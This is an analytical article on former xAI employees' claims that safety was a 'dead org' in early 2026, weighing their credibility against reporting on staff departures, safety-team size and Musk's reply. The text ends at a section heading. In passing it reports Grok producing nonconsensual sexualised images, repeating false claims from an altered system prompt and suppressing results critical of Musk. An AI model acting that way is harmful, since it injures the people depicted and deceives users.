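# Former xAI employees' claim that safety was a "dead org"

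## xAI, Grok and the departures of February 2026

xAI is the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. Its best-known product is Grok, a chatbot that people use in an app and inside X, the social network that used to be Twitter. In February 2026, while the company was changing hands and losing senior staff, two of its former employees spoke anonymously to the technology news site The Verge. One said that safety was "a dead org" at xAI, "org" being office shorthand for a department. The other said that there was "zero safety whatsoever". Field (2026), in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, published both accounts on 13 February, at the end of a week in which two cofounders resigned and Musk reorganised the company.

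### Why Musk founded the company

Musk had warned about AI for almost a decade before he set up a company to build it. In a 2014 speech he compared it to "summoning the demon", and in 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that it was a fundamental risk to civilisation and needed regulation. He had also been involved with two of his future competitors, sitting on the original board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until 2018 and investing early in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*). By 2023 he worried that Microsoft might have more control over OpenAI than OpenAI's leaders realised, and he objected to companies profiting from the technology.

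xAI opened in July 2023 with a website that held little beyond a list of names and a goal, to "understand the true nature of the universe". The company listed as its adviser Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an organisation that warns about the dangers of developing AI too fast. Pastis took this as a hint of Musk's old concerns. Musk's own phrase for the AI he wanted was "maximally truth-seeking". A safer rival to OpenAI and a more truthful one need not be the same thing, however. A refusal to answer a dangerous question may protect people, but someone who prizes candour above all may count it as a fault.

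Musk founded the company with eleven other people, many of them from DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. News reports give the number of cofounders as twelve or eleven, depending on whether they count Musk. Reuters' *xAI Co-Founders Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba Join Exodus* (2026) includes him in the twelve.

### X, xAI and SpaceX under one roof

In March 2025 Musk merged xAI, the maker of Grok, with X, the social network where many people encountered Grok. On 2 February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined business with shares. SpaceX and xAI together were reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing people familiar with the deal, put SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Neither company was publicly traded at the time, so these figures could not be checked against a market price.

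*Elon Musk merges SpaceX with xAI (and X)* (Peters, 2026) reprinted SpaceX's announcement, which said the reason for the merger was the shortage of power and cooling for data centres on Earth. Musk wanted to put them in orbit. According to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), sceptics thought the plainer explanation was that xAI needed huge sums for chips and electricity, which SpaceX could help to supply. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps as early as June, so the run of resignations at its new AI business came at an awkward time.

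The company that the two former employees knew as xAI has since changed its name more than once. Some news reports called it "SpaceXAI" by May 2026, but the company adopted that name and a new logo only on 6 July (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). On 4 October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The company's website used the new name by 22 October (SpaceXSI, 2026, *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network*).

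### How a company sets a chatbot's behaviour

In a filing for its share sale, SpaceX counted about 117 million monthly users of Grok's features at the end of March 2026, up from about 89 million three months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). What Grok will and will not produce depends on decisions the company makes in several places.

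A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, engineers run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any text, including a racist tirade or instructions for a weapon. In a second stage, engineers train it on examples of good answers and score its own attempts, so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use this stage to train the model to refuse some requests and to set much of its tone. The model then tends strongly to behave as trained, but a user can sometimes get around a refusal by rewording the request.

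Fortune (2026) reported that Musk told SpaceX employees in August 2026 that the company would train Grok on the "sum total" of its information, including their own work, and that they would "effectively be the parents of the AI".

The system prompt is much easier to change. It is a set of plain-language instructions that the company gives the model before the user types anything, such as to be brief or to avoid giving medical doses. An employee with access can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and the change immediately affects every conversation that uses it. In 2025, someone altered Grok's system prompt, and Grok answered questions on all sorts of subjects with false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans. *xAI Blasts Off*, an article on xAI's merger with SpaceX, notes that the company blamed a rogue employee.

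A filter is a program separate from the model. It checks the user's request before the model receives it, or the answer before the user sees it, and blocks whatever matches a forbidden category. Because it does not depend on the model's training, it can stop material that the model would otherwise provide. But it covers only the categories its developers chose, so a filter for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may not block a degrading picture of an adult.

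The company also sets product rules, which are decisions about the service around the model. It decides whether a feature exists, who may use it, whether users must prove their age and whether results appear in public. These can be the bluntest and most dependable limits, since users cannot unlock a missing feature by prompting the model. But a rule for one product may not apply to another that runs on the same model.

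Developers call all of these limits guardrails. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a version without clothes. A product rule could bar edits to photographs of real people, a filter could catch the wording of the request or the finished picture, the system prompt could contain an instruction to decline, and the company could have trained the model to decline even without one. If the picture still comes out, each of these guardrails either failed or was missing. A company is supposed to discover this in a safety review, before the public does. In the review, people or automated tests try the model and its guardrails, and somebody has the authority to hold back the release.

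The example resembles what had just happened. At the end of 2025, users flooded X with sexualised pictures made with Grok without the consent of the people shown. Some of the pictures allegedly showed children. Governments in many countries began to scrutinise the company, which said after some delay that it had changed Grok to block such images, as Nolan recounted.

### The week of 9 to 13 February

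Tony Wu, the cofounder who led xAI's work on reasoning, was the first to leave. Nolan dated Wu's announcement to Monday 9 February, but Wayt, in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover*, put it early on Tuesday. The Hong Kong news outlet am730 (2026) printed a copy of the post that is also dated Tuesday. Time zones probably explain the difference, since a post made late on Monday evening in California would be dated Tuesday further east.

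Jimmy Ba's resignation followed late on Tuesday. His exit bears more directly on the anonymous accounts than Wu's does because he had led the company's research and safety efforts. A lawsuit by Devin Kim also alleges that Ba was involved in disputes over safety there. Ba did not give such disputes as a reason for leaving. He thanked Musk and promised to "continue to stay close as a friend of the team". According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that the resignation followed tensions over demands to improve the models' performance.

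Six of the twelve cofounders had now left. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in mid-2024, Christian Szegedy left in February 2025, and Igor Babuschkin left that August to start a venture capital firm. Greg Yang left in January 2026 because of illness.

Other staff were also leaving, and the counts rose as reporters found more of their posts. TechCrunch's *Senior engineers, including co-founders, exit xAI amid controversy* (2026) reported that at least nine engineers had announced their exits within a week, though two of them had left a few weeks earlier. TechCrunch later put the total at eleven. Both totals include the cofounders Wu and Ba, so the higher one covers nine other people.

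Departing employees hardly mentioned safety in the farewell posts that the press quoted. Vahid Kazemi wrote that all AI laboratories were "building the exact same thing, and it's boring". One colleague wanted to work on speeding up science, and another was founding an AI infrastructure company with other former employees. Field pointed out that the merger had made such moves easier to afford for employees who held shares, since xAI's shareholders reportedly received $250 billion in new shares. The silence about safety is weak evidence, though, because people who have just left a powerful employer, and may still own part of it, have good reason to be polite in public.

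Musk addressed the staff that same week, on the evening of Tuesday 10 February. The New York Times listened to the meeting, and Conger and Mac (2026) reported on it in *Elon Musk wants to build an AI satellite factory on the moon*. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) dated it to Wednesday 11 February, as did Oreskovic (2026) in *Elon Musk reorgs xAI amid talent X-odus*, which drew on Bloomberg. xAI posted a 45-minute video of the meeting on X that Wednesday, according to BusinessGhana's *xAI lays out interplanetary ambitions in public all hands*.

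Much of the talk concerned a factory on the moon that would build AI satellites. The practical news was a new structure with four parts:

- Grok, meaning the main chatbot and its voice version
- Coding
- Imagine, which makes images and video
- Macrohard, a project to imitate the work of entire companies with AI agents (the name is a joke about Microsoft)

Musk told the employees, "What matters is velocity and acceleration," and said that some people are better suited to the early stages of a company than to the later ones. He wrote on X that the reorganisation was meant to "improve speed of execution" and "unfortunately required parting ways with some people".

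It is unclear how many of the departing employees Musk meant. According to BusinessGhana, he described the departures as layoffs, but Wu had written "I resigned from xAI today". Both may be accurate, since Musk spoke only of "some people" and employees can resign under pressure from above. No published list separates those who chose to leave from those Musk dismissed. The Verge's article appeared two days after the video.

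### What became of the staff

A month later, in March, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from the foundations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, reported that Macrohard was on pause after its leader, the cofounder Toby Pohlen, left within weeks of his appointment. Musk was also going back through rejected job applications to find people to hire. His complaint was about competitiveness, above all that xAI's coding tools could not match those of OpenAI and Anthropic. This lends some support to what both of The Verge's sources said about the company being stuck playing catch-up, but not to what they said about safety.

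The last two cofounders besides Musk, pretraining lead Manuel Kroiss and close Musk aide Ross Nordeen, had left by 28 March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

By mid-May, more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on the Grok models had left since the SpaceX purchase, through layoffs, firings and resignations, not counting the cofounders. The Information, a technology news site, got the figure from several people with knowledge of the departures. PoweredbyAI's *Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI has been bleeding staff since its merger* (2026) reports that at least eleven of them went to Meta and at least seven to Thinking Machines Lab, a younger AI company, while the core pretraining team shrank to a handful of people. These figures do not show how many of those who left worked on safety.

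SpaceX brought in replacements by buying Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion in a deal completed in August. Musk reportedly told his new employees that xAI had "fallen behind" (Pearl, 2026, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*). New models continued to come out, including Grok 4.7 in September.

The latest count is from November 2026, when the company laid off around 60 people in a week, removing most of the team behind Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Together with the departures up to May, that makes more than 110 people, not counting the cofounders or anyone who left over the summer. A few employees stayed to keep Imagine running, and users could still access the tool, according to 界面's Chinese report, *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026).

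## What the two former employees said, and how far their word goes

Field spoke to both former employees and agreed not to publish their names. The first left xAI "earlier this year", which was at most about six weeks before the article came out. The second left before Musk's reorganisation, and Field gave no more precise date. The article doesn't give either man's job title or team. Other writers soon treated the two accounts as one, but the men made different claims, and one worded his more carefully.

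### Two accounts

The first source told Field that many people at xAI were disillusioned with its disregard for safety and its focus on sexual or otherwise explicit ("NSFW") material. Grok had turned towards such material partly because the company had let its safety team go. He said little or no safety review of the models remained beyond basic filters against such things as child sexual abuse material. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. He also said that the company's leaders disagreed about which features to build, and that infighting sometimes held up the work. By his account, staff used a group chat on X, which included Musk and the whole company, to settle many questions about what to release.

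The second source said more bluntly that "there is zero safety whatsoever in the company", meaning for both the image model and the chatbot. He blamed Musk, who he said was actively trying to make the model "more unhinged" because to Musk safety "means censorship, in a sense". He said employees survived "by shutting up and doing what Elon wants". He also said engineers would immediately "push to prod", or release new code or models to users, and that for a long time no human reviewed the work first.

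Taken literally, the two accounts conflict. A filter against CSAM is a safety measure, so if the first source is right about the filters, the second is wrong about "zero". The second source was probably exaggerating, or he meant that nobody at xAI treated safety as their job. The first source's account is more useful because it is specific enough to check.

The remark about human review is also ambiguous. "For a long time" suggests that reviews may have started eventually, and Field did not report when. It is also unclear what kind of review the second source meant. At most software companies, a second engineer reads new code before it goes live, mainly to catch bugs. Skipping that step is careless, but it is separate from testing models for dangerous answers, and a company could do either without the other.

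Both men also had a complaint unrelated to safety, that xAI was only trying to catch up with its rivals. The first thought the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase", with staff who worked fast but never made a sudden leap past OpenAI or Anthropic. The second, who accused xAI of having no safety at all, said "Everything is a catch-up" and saw "almost zero risky bet" in its research. His two criticisms are compatible, since a company can copy its rivals' ideas and still be reckless about what it releases.

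### What they could have known

Employees may describe what they saw, heard or did themselves, repeat what other people told them, or give their own conclusions about why something happened or what somebody wanted. It is rarely clear from a short press quotation which of these a statement is. Hearsay may well be true, but it is only as reliable as the person it came from, whom readers usually cannot identify.

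| Claim | Source | How he could know |
|---|---|---|
| Many colleagues were disillusioned | First | First-hand for the colleagues he talked to; "many" is an estimate |
| xAI let its safety team go | First | He could see people disappear; why each one left is probably hearsay |
| Little review remained beyond basic filters | First | First-hand if he worked on releases |
| Losing the team helped turn Grok towards NSFW material | First | His own conclusion about a cause |
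| Infighting sometimes held up the work | First | Partly first-hand, partly an impression |
| A group chat with Musk settled many releases | First | First-hand, since the whole company was in the chat |
| "Zero safety" in chatbot and image model | Second | A judgement, and one that requires knowing both products |
| Engineers released work at once, long without human review | Second | First-hand for his own team's work |
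| Musk wanted Grok "more unhinged" | Second | He could hear an order; the motive is his own conclusion |
| People survive by "shutting up" | Second | His own experience, extended to others |

The claim about the group chat is the safest of these to rely on, because hundreds of colleagues could have contradicted it. An engineer who releases something knows whether anyone had to approve it, but he knows less about reviews of other people's work. Two or three specialists could test whether a model would help with weapons without an engineer on the voice product ever hearing of it. Both men's statements about review are therefore decent evidence about the releases they took part in and weaker evidence about the company as a whole.

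It would help to have evidence for the same fact that does not come, directly or indirectly, from the same witness. There is some for the speed of releases, and part of it comes from Sulaiman Ghori, an xAI engineer who admired the company. "No one tells me 'no'," he said on a podcast in January 2026, adding that he could usually implement a good idea the same day, according to *xAI Engineer Departs Company Days After Viral Podcast Appearance Revealing Internal Insights* (2026). IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* recounts that he also said one person with about 20 AI agents was rebuilding the company's core production APIs, the interfaces that let programs use one another's functions. Because Ghori offered all this as a reason to join, it is good support for the second source's picture of engineers working unchecked, although he was talking about speed and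 not about safety.

An earlier episode is also consistent with the former employees' account. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok was ignoring results that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the chief engineer publicly said one employee had changed the live system prompt, and that the company reversed the change after users complained. Blaming an individual suited the company, but the explanation also implied that one employee could alter Grok for the public without anyone stopping the change. This happened a year before The Verge's article, so it fits "for a long time" but cannot show how xAI worked in early 2026.

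Gold had reported something similar about Musk's wishes for CNN in January, in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*. One source told Gold that Musk had long been "unhappy about over-censoring" on Grok and had complained to staff at a meeting about restrictions on its image and video generator. CNN described this person only as having "knowledge of the situation at xAI", so the source may have been at the meeting or only heard about it afterwards. If Musk did order looser restrictions, he could have had several motives, such as winning users or reducing needless refusals. The second source may have said "in a sense" to acknowledge that he was interpreting Musk and not quoting him.

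### Fear, grievance and silence

The first source asked for anonymity out of fear of retaliation. Field did not give the second man's reason, but his remark about surviving by "shutting up" suggests a similar one. The timing of Ghori's exit shows why an xAI employee might have been nervous about talking to a reporter. He announced that he had left the company four days after the podcast came out on 15 January. Many people assumed that xAI had fired him for talking too freely, IBTimes UK reported, although he had praised the company and had been recruiting for his team only days earlier. Nobody has confirmed this. Neither Ghori nor xAI nor Musk answered questions about his exit, according to Business Insider's *10 quotes about xAI and Elon Musk from the engineer*. Four months after The Verge's article, Devin Kim put his name to such complaints in a lawsuit, alleging that xAI had fired him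 for making them, as Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported.

A truthful person might hide his name out of fear, but a person with a grudge would also ask for anonymity. Without a name, readers can't tell which he is, because they can't look up whether he lost an argument with his manager or went to work for a competitor.

Reporters also hear from a biased sample of employees. People who leave a company tend to be less happy with it than people who stay, and the angriest of those who leave have the most reason to call a journalist. Field's article invited current and former xAI employees to send tips, a normal practice that adds to this effect. A month earlier, Field had also written The Verge's *Under Musk, the Grok disaster was inevitable*, which argued that the company's problems were "baked in". Field therefore already had a view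 of xAI when the two men described it, though that is no reason to doubt the quotations.

The two men's discontent matters a lot for the claim that "many people were disillusioned", because a discontented man probably has discontented friends. It matters much less for the claims about the group chat or the missing review, since an engineer would know whether a release needed approval, happy or not. Former staff also have some reasons not to criticize the company. Field did not report whether these two men held SpaceX shares, but if they did, bad publicity before the share sale could have cost them money.

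The article contains no reply from xAI and does not mention a request for one. That is a weakness, because a company can sometimes refute a specific claim with a document or a date. A request might not have achieved much, though. When Gold asked for comment in January, xAI sent only an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies". Musk did answer the reports within two days, posting on X the slogan that MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) used as its headline. But xAI's general silence towards the press is not an admission, since it would presumably have ignored a false story as readily as a true one.

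### The Washington Post's investigation

Field referred readers to separate reporting published earlier the same month. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin of The Washington Post, drew on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and several people familiar with Musk's thinking. Some spoke anonymously because, the reporters wrote, they feared professional retribution. The reporters also had documents. Musk, xAI and X did not answer their detailed requests for comment.

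The investigation has a much broader base than two interviews, but its claims are not equally well supported. Documents support some of them. The reporters obtained a waiver in which xAI asked staff to accept working with sexual and violent material, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. The reporters also obtained and verified code from Grok's website containing the instructions for its flirtatious AI companions. Three people described xAI's original rule that staff should skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's outputs, and two described how the rule changed. Two people said that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned management about the image tools. The claim about how often the image generator obeyed requests to undress somebody rests only on one employee's estimate.

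Two people made the claim closest to "dead org". They said that the AI safety team, which was meant to prevent major harms such as help with cyberweapons, had only two or three members for most of 2025. This supports the first source's impression that xAI spent very little on safety, but it doesn't show that xAI abolished the team.

Nothing in either article rules out that the Post and The Verge shared a source. Both sets of reporters were looking for former xAI staff in the same few weeks, and someone willing to talk to one newsroom might well talk to another. If one man spoke to both, the articles' agreement on the thin safety staffing would partly be his account reported twice. The risk is greatest for this claim because few people would know the size of such a small team. It is lower for the rest of the Post's investigation, much of which came from former X employees and from people who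 worked with the "AI tutors" labelling Grok's answers, while The Verge's two men talked mostly about releases and research strategy. There is no such risk for the waiver and the code.

A subtler problem is that the Post published first, so the two men may have read its article before they spoke to Field or decided how to describe the company. People do not always remember which details they saw for themselves and which they read.

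Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk and is quoted in the Post's article, cannot be either of them. She said on the record that he often showed her his messages telling xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based", internet slang for openly defying polite standards, which is close to "more unhinged". She is far from neutral, because she is fighting Musk for custody of the child and Grok users had made degrading pictures of her. But she, CNN's source and The Verge's second source were probably in quite different positions, and all three describe an owner pushing for fewer limits. Together, their accounts make that part of the second source's claim more credible than a single anonymous quotation could.

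The first source's weakest claim is "due partly to the safety team being let go", which is hard to reconcile with the Post's timeline. Siddiqui and colleagues dated xAI's turn towards sexual material to the spring and summer of 2025, but three senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced their departures only in early December. If he meant these departures, they came too late to have started the turn, although they may have removed people who would have resisted the next step. He may instead have meant earlier dismissals that the press did not report.

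According to the investigation, xAI tried to recruit more people for its AI safety team after the January scandal over undressed pictures. The former employee who left that month may have missed this. His description of the department could have been accurate when he left but out of date by the time Field quoted him in the present tense.

### Did concern about safety cause the departures?

Field presented the two accounts as signs that people disliked the direction Musk had taken, but did not quote either man on his own reasons for leaving. Both had left before the reorganisation, and possibly before the resignations of 10 February, so what they knew of other people's reasons was probably hearsay.

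People who announced their departures under their own names gave other reasons in their farewell posts. *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* (Curry, 2026) notes that both departing cofounders spoke warmly of their time at xAI. The reported tensions over performance before Jimmy Ba's exit fit the complaint about catching up better than the complaint about safety.

One farewell post may have expressed the opposite worry, that xAI had interfered with its model too much. A former employee who was starting an infrastructure company called Nuraline wrote that he had seen "raw intelligence" get "lobotomized by the finest human errors". Chatbot users often call a model lobotomised when they think restrictions have made it stupid, but his sentence is too vague to be sure he meant that.

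People usually leave a job for several reasons, and disgust at Grok's sexual content could have made an offer elsewhere more attractive. But nobody has shown that safety was the deciding reason for any named person who left that week.

### How the story changed in the retelling

Other outlets picked up the article within a day or two, and most of them strengthened its claims. TechCrunch had already remarked on how quickly talk of a "mass exodus" was growing on X, but on 14 February its own article, *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026), attributed the disillusionment among staff to both sources, although Field had it only from the first. The article also reported that eleven engineers and two cofounders were leaving, whereas TechCrunch's earlier count of eleven had included the cofounders.

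Ha wrote that the disregard for safety had led to worldwide scrutiny after people used Grok to make more than a million sexualised images. That figure was the biggest addition, and neither of Field's sources had given one. It comes from outside researchers, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had estimated about three million such images over eleven days. A reader of the TechCrunch version could easily think the two insiders had revealed the figure.

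The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* attributed the two former employees' complaint to the departing founders. Field had not described either source as a founder, and no departing founder had publicly cited safety concerns as a reason for leaving. The article also mixed Vahid Kazemi's farewell post with the anonymous complaints about catching up.

Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* describes the two sources as "several former staffers" and says the second had "recently left". Field had written only that this source left before the restructuring. If he last saw the company in 2024, his statement about human review is worth much less.

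By 15 February, the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC had turned the first source's remark that xAI had let the safety team go into a report on its news page that Musk had "dismantled" the safety department. The same article wrongly gave the number of remaining cofounders as twelve, when six of the original twelve had left.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles about harm from AI. Its entry on the affair, *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls*, classifies the coverage as an "AI incident", the monitor's label for harm that has already happened. The entry states as fact that lax safety led Grok to generate over a million sexualised images, and it cites the resignations as further support. The page makes clear that an AI system wrote this text, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. The entry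 summarises articles that go back to the same two interviews, but a researcher who didn't follow its links might take it for an international body's confirmation of what the two men said.

Some later criticism of xAI did not depend on the two former employees. In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked the US defence secretary how his department would manage the risks of using Grok in classified systems. Her letter cited The Wall Street Journal on warnings from government agencies and The New York Times on the images, but not The Verge.

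## Whether xAI still had a safety team, and Musk's reply

The first source's phrase was about people, and only indirectly about Grok. A safety organisation is a group of employees assigned to find and prevent particular harms, with the time and authority to do it. Neither filters nor a written policy proves that such a group exists. A filter, for example, can run for years after the engineers who built it have left. A company can also employ a diligent safety team and overrule it every time, in which case the team makes the product no safer.

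### Four groups called "safety"

Press reports use "safety team" for at least four groups of people around xAI and X, whose work is quite different:

- The AI safety team tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody to make a weapon, and trains them to refuse.
- Product safety and model behaviour staff work on what users meet every day, such as which pictures the image tool will make and how Grok talks.
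- X's content moderators enforce the social network's rules, mostly by finding and removing posts after users have published them.
- Outside advisers, such as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, give opinions but do not work for the company and cannot hold up a release.

"Dead org" probably doesn't refer to the moderators, since X's safety staff were active enough in 2025 to warn management about the image tools. Siddiqui and colleagues add that these staff struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact with their concerns, so the gap in safety staffing seems to have been at xAI. X and xAI were by then one company, so the second source's "zero safety" is wrong if the moderators are counted, but he was probably thinking only of the people who built Grok.

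Hendrycks is an even less likely candidate because he was an adviser, and somebody inside the company has to run safety tests. He still played a visible part in xAI's safety work. Fortune (2025) reported that after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a public safety report, he told critics that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

That leaves the AI safety team and the product safety and model behaviour staff. The first source linked the loss of "the safety team" to Grok's turn towards sexual material, which falls under product safety and model behaviour. The Post's figure of two or three people refers to the AI safety team. Commentators have used that figure to support the quotation, but the figure and the quotation may refer to different people. In such a small operation, the same people may also have done both jobs, in which case the distinction meant little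 in practice.

### Two or three people

Siddiqui and colleagues compared xAI's team with the "dozens" of people on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI was larger, had more products, and may count people as safety staff whom xAI would have called ordinary researchers. But two or three people is very few for the work. xAI's Risk Management Framework, last updated on 20 August (xAI, 2025), covers two broad dangers, malicious use and loss of control over a model. Malicious use alone involves biology, chemistry and computer security, and few people know all three well enough to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help an attacker. Devin Kim, an engineer who later sued the company, also put the number of safety staff at three, out of 200.

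In May 2026 two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, joined several AI safety nonprofits in a letter warning investors about xAI before SpaceX's share sale. According to WIRED's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn*, the letter cited the Post for the claim that xAI had "two or three" people working on safety as of January. The Post's sources, however, had described most of 2025, and only the AI safety team, not product safety staff or X's moderators. By January the number could have been lower, because people had left in December, or higher, because xAI had begun to recruit.

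### The departures of December 2025

The Post gave the roles, but not the names, of the three senior safety staff who announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Moth's blog post *Half of xAI's Co-Founders Are Gone. The Safety Team Went With Them* names three people who fit. Norman Mu led the safety team for post-training (the stage after pretraining) and for reasoning models. Vincent Stark was head of product safety. Alex Chen led the work on Grok's personality and behaviour. The roles match closely enough that these are almost certainly the same three people.

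Moth mistakenly put their departures in the same week as the cofounders' resignations in February. Among other mistakes, Moth also credited The Verge's "dead org" quotation to TechCrunch. The Post's date is preferable because its reporters had interviewed former staff, while Moth had compiled other outlets' articles.

Mu, Stark and Chen announced their exits about three weeks before the flood of undressed pictures on X began, so they weren't protesting against it or taking the blame for it, as they might have been if they had left in February. xAI went into its worst scandal after losing, or while losing, the people who led its work on such problems. They might not have prevented it even if they had stayed, since X's safety staff had by then been warning management for months without much effect.

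Field's article doesn't put the phrase about the safety team "being let go" in quotation marks, so it may be Field's summary rather than the first source's wording. The phrase suggests dismissal, but Mu sounds proud of his job in his farewell post on X, as Moth quotes it. Mu called it "my great privilege to lead the safety team" and credited the team with the company's first official risk management framework, first model cards (reports on a model and its safety tests) and first rounds of safety training.

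In the passage Moth quotes, Mu did not say whether he had resigned. His warm tone is weak evidence that he left by choice, because many employers expect a gracious farewell, and someone who has just lost his job may want one on the record for the next employer. Moth quotes nothing from Stark or Chen. The safest reading is that xAI lost its safety leaders, but it is unclear whether they resigned or xAI dismissed them.

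Mu's list is more informative about the team than about his exit. It shows that the team existed and finished real work, but also that xAI started this work late. If Mu meant the August 2025 framework, the company had no official version for its first two years.

Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who oversaw xAI's safety work, also left the company on 10 February 2026. Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba, who was Kim's supervisor, refused to carry it out, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. If that is true, Ba obstructed safety work while nominally in charge of it, and his departure may have removed little protection.

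Field noticed that the new organisation chart contained no safety team, and none of the four areas that Bloomberg listed was for safety. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four areas were products, and none was for legal work or finance either. A small safety group could have sat inside the team for Grok's main model. Still, the heads of coding and video appeared directly under Musk on the chart, and nobody responsible for safety did. At the meeting where he presented it, Musk told staff, "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader."

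### Hiring after the January scandal

By the time The Verge published the two men's accounts, xAI had advertised new safety jobs as part of its recruiting push, along with a job for a manager to deal with law enforcement, according to the Post. One advertisement was for an engineer to build machine-learning models that detect and remove forbidden content "in areas like abuse, spam, and child safety". The scandal had shown that this work was needed, but the work is closer to product safety and moderation than to testing whether Grok would help with a cyberattack.

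Two later advertisements show the same leaning. xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, undated and no longer open, describes a job in Bastrop, Texas, managing the analysts who enforce the rules on X and Grok and handle appeals. It mentions "minimizing existential risks" among the benefits of this work, but the manager's daily duties are those of a content moderation office. The job includes weekend shifts, and the advertisement warns about pornography and violent threats.

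xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), posted on 1 June, was for a product safety engineer on the Imagine team. The salary was $180,000 to $440,000 a year plus shares, so this was a senior technical job and not a token one. The engineer would build systems to detect and block harmful pictures, measure risks such as deepfakes, and respond to incidents. None of the listed duties was to approve a release or hold one back.

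That advertisement uses the name SpaceXSI, which Musk announced only in October, so the company must have updated it at least four months after posting it. Either xAI was struggling to fill the job or it wanted several such engineers. Reports of the November layoffs on the Imagine team did not cover whether any safety engineers were among those who left.

A job advertisement is evidence that a company intends to hire and has a budget for it, but not that anyone holds the job. The same applies to xAI's *Trust & Safety*, an undated page on the company's website, which states that xAI actively hires safety researchers and evaluates its models from pretraining through to release. Hiring for safety work is hard to reconcile with having abolished it for good, but easily consistent with having let it shrink to almost nothing.

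xAI also kept updating its safety documents after Mu left. xAI (2025) issued a new safety framework dated 31 December, about four weeks after the three announcements and a day before a California law began to require such documents from large AI developers. Mu's team may have drafted it before he left, but remaining staff or lawyers must have finished it. xAI (2026) then revised the framework, effective 30 June. The revised version assigns dangers to "risk owners", employees responsible for reducing a particular risk and watching for incidents. It does not name these employees or specify how many there are, and it does not mention a head of safety or a safety team.

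No successor to Mu is publicly known, nor is any later headcount for the team. This is a strange gap for a company whose chatbot so many people use. A safety chief unknown outside the company might do good work, but regulators, researchers and X's own moderators would not know whom to contact.

The first source's description of safety as a "dead org" fits early 2026 fairly well. The AI safety team had always been tiny, its leader had left, and so had the heads of product safety and model behaviour. If Mu was one of the two or three people in the Post's count, his exit left one or two. No evidence shows that xAI formally closed the team, or that the team was still that small by the summer.

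### "Everyone's job is safety"

Musk responded publicly on X, though not to The Verge. He was replying to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI and had posted quotations from Field's article without comment. Musk must have replied between 13 February, when the article appeared, and 15 February, when MEXC carried the reply. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* reproduces the reply in full.

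Musk wrote that "everyone's job is safety" at xAI, and that safety was "not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added, "Tesla has no safety team and is the safest car." He said SpaceX also had no safety team and had the safest rocket, and that NASA trusted SpaceX's Dragon capsule most to fly astronauts.

As an argument, this comes to four steps:

1. Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams.
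2. Their products are nevertheless the safest of their kind.
3. A separate safety department is a powerless fake that exists to calm outsiders.
4. Therefore xAI does not need one, provided that everybody there treats safety as part of the job.

Musk's reply did not deny that xAI's safety team was gone. If anything, he defended its absence, which unexpectedly supports the first source. But he was replying quickly to a critic, and xAI was advertising for safety staff at the time, so his post is poor evidence of how many safety staff it had. Mowshowitz pointed out that Musk also did not address the more serious accusation, that engineers released work straight to the public without human review. A company with no safety department could still require such a review.

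### Do Tesla and SpaceX manage without safety staff?

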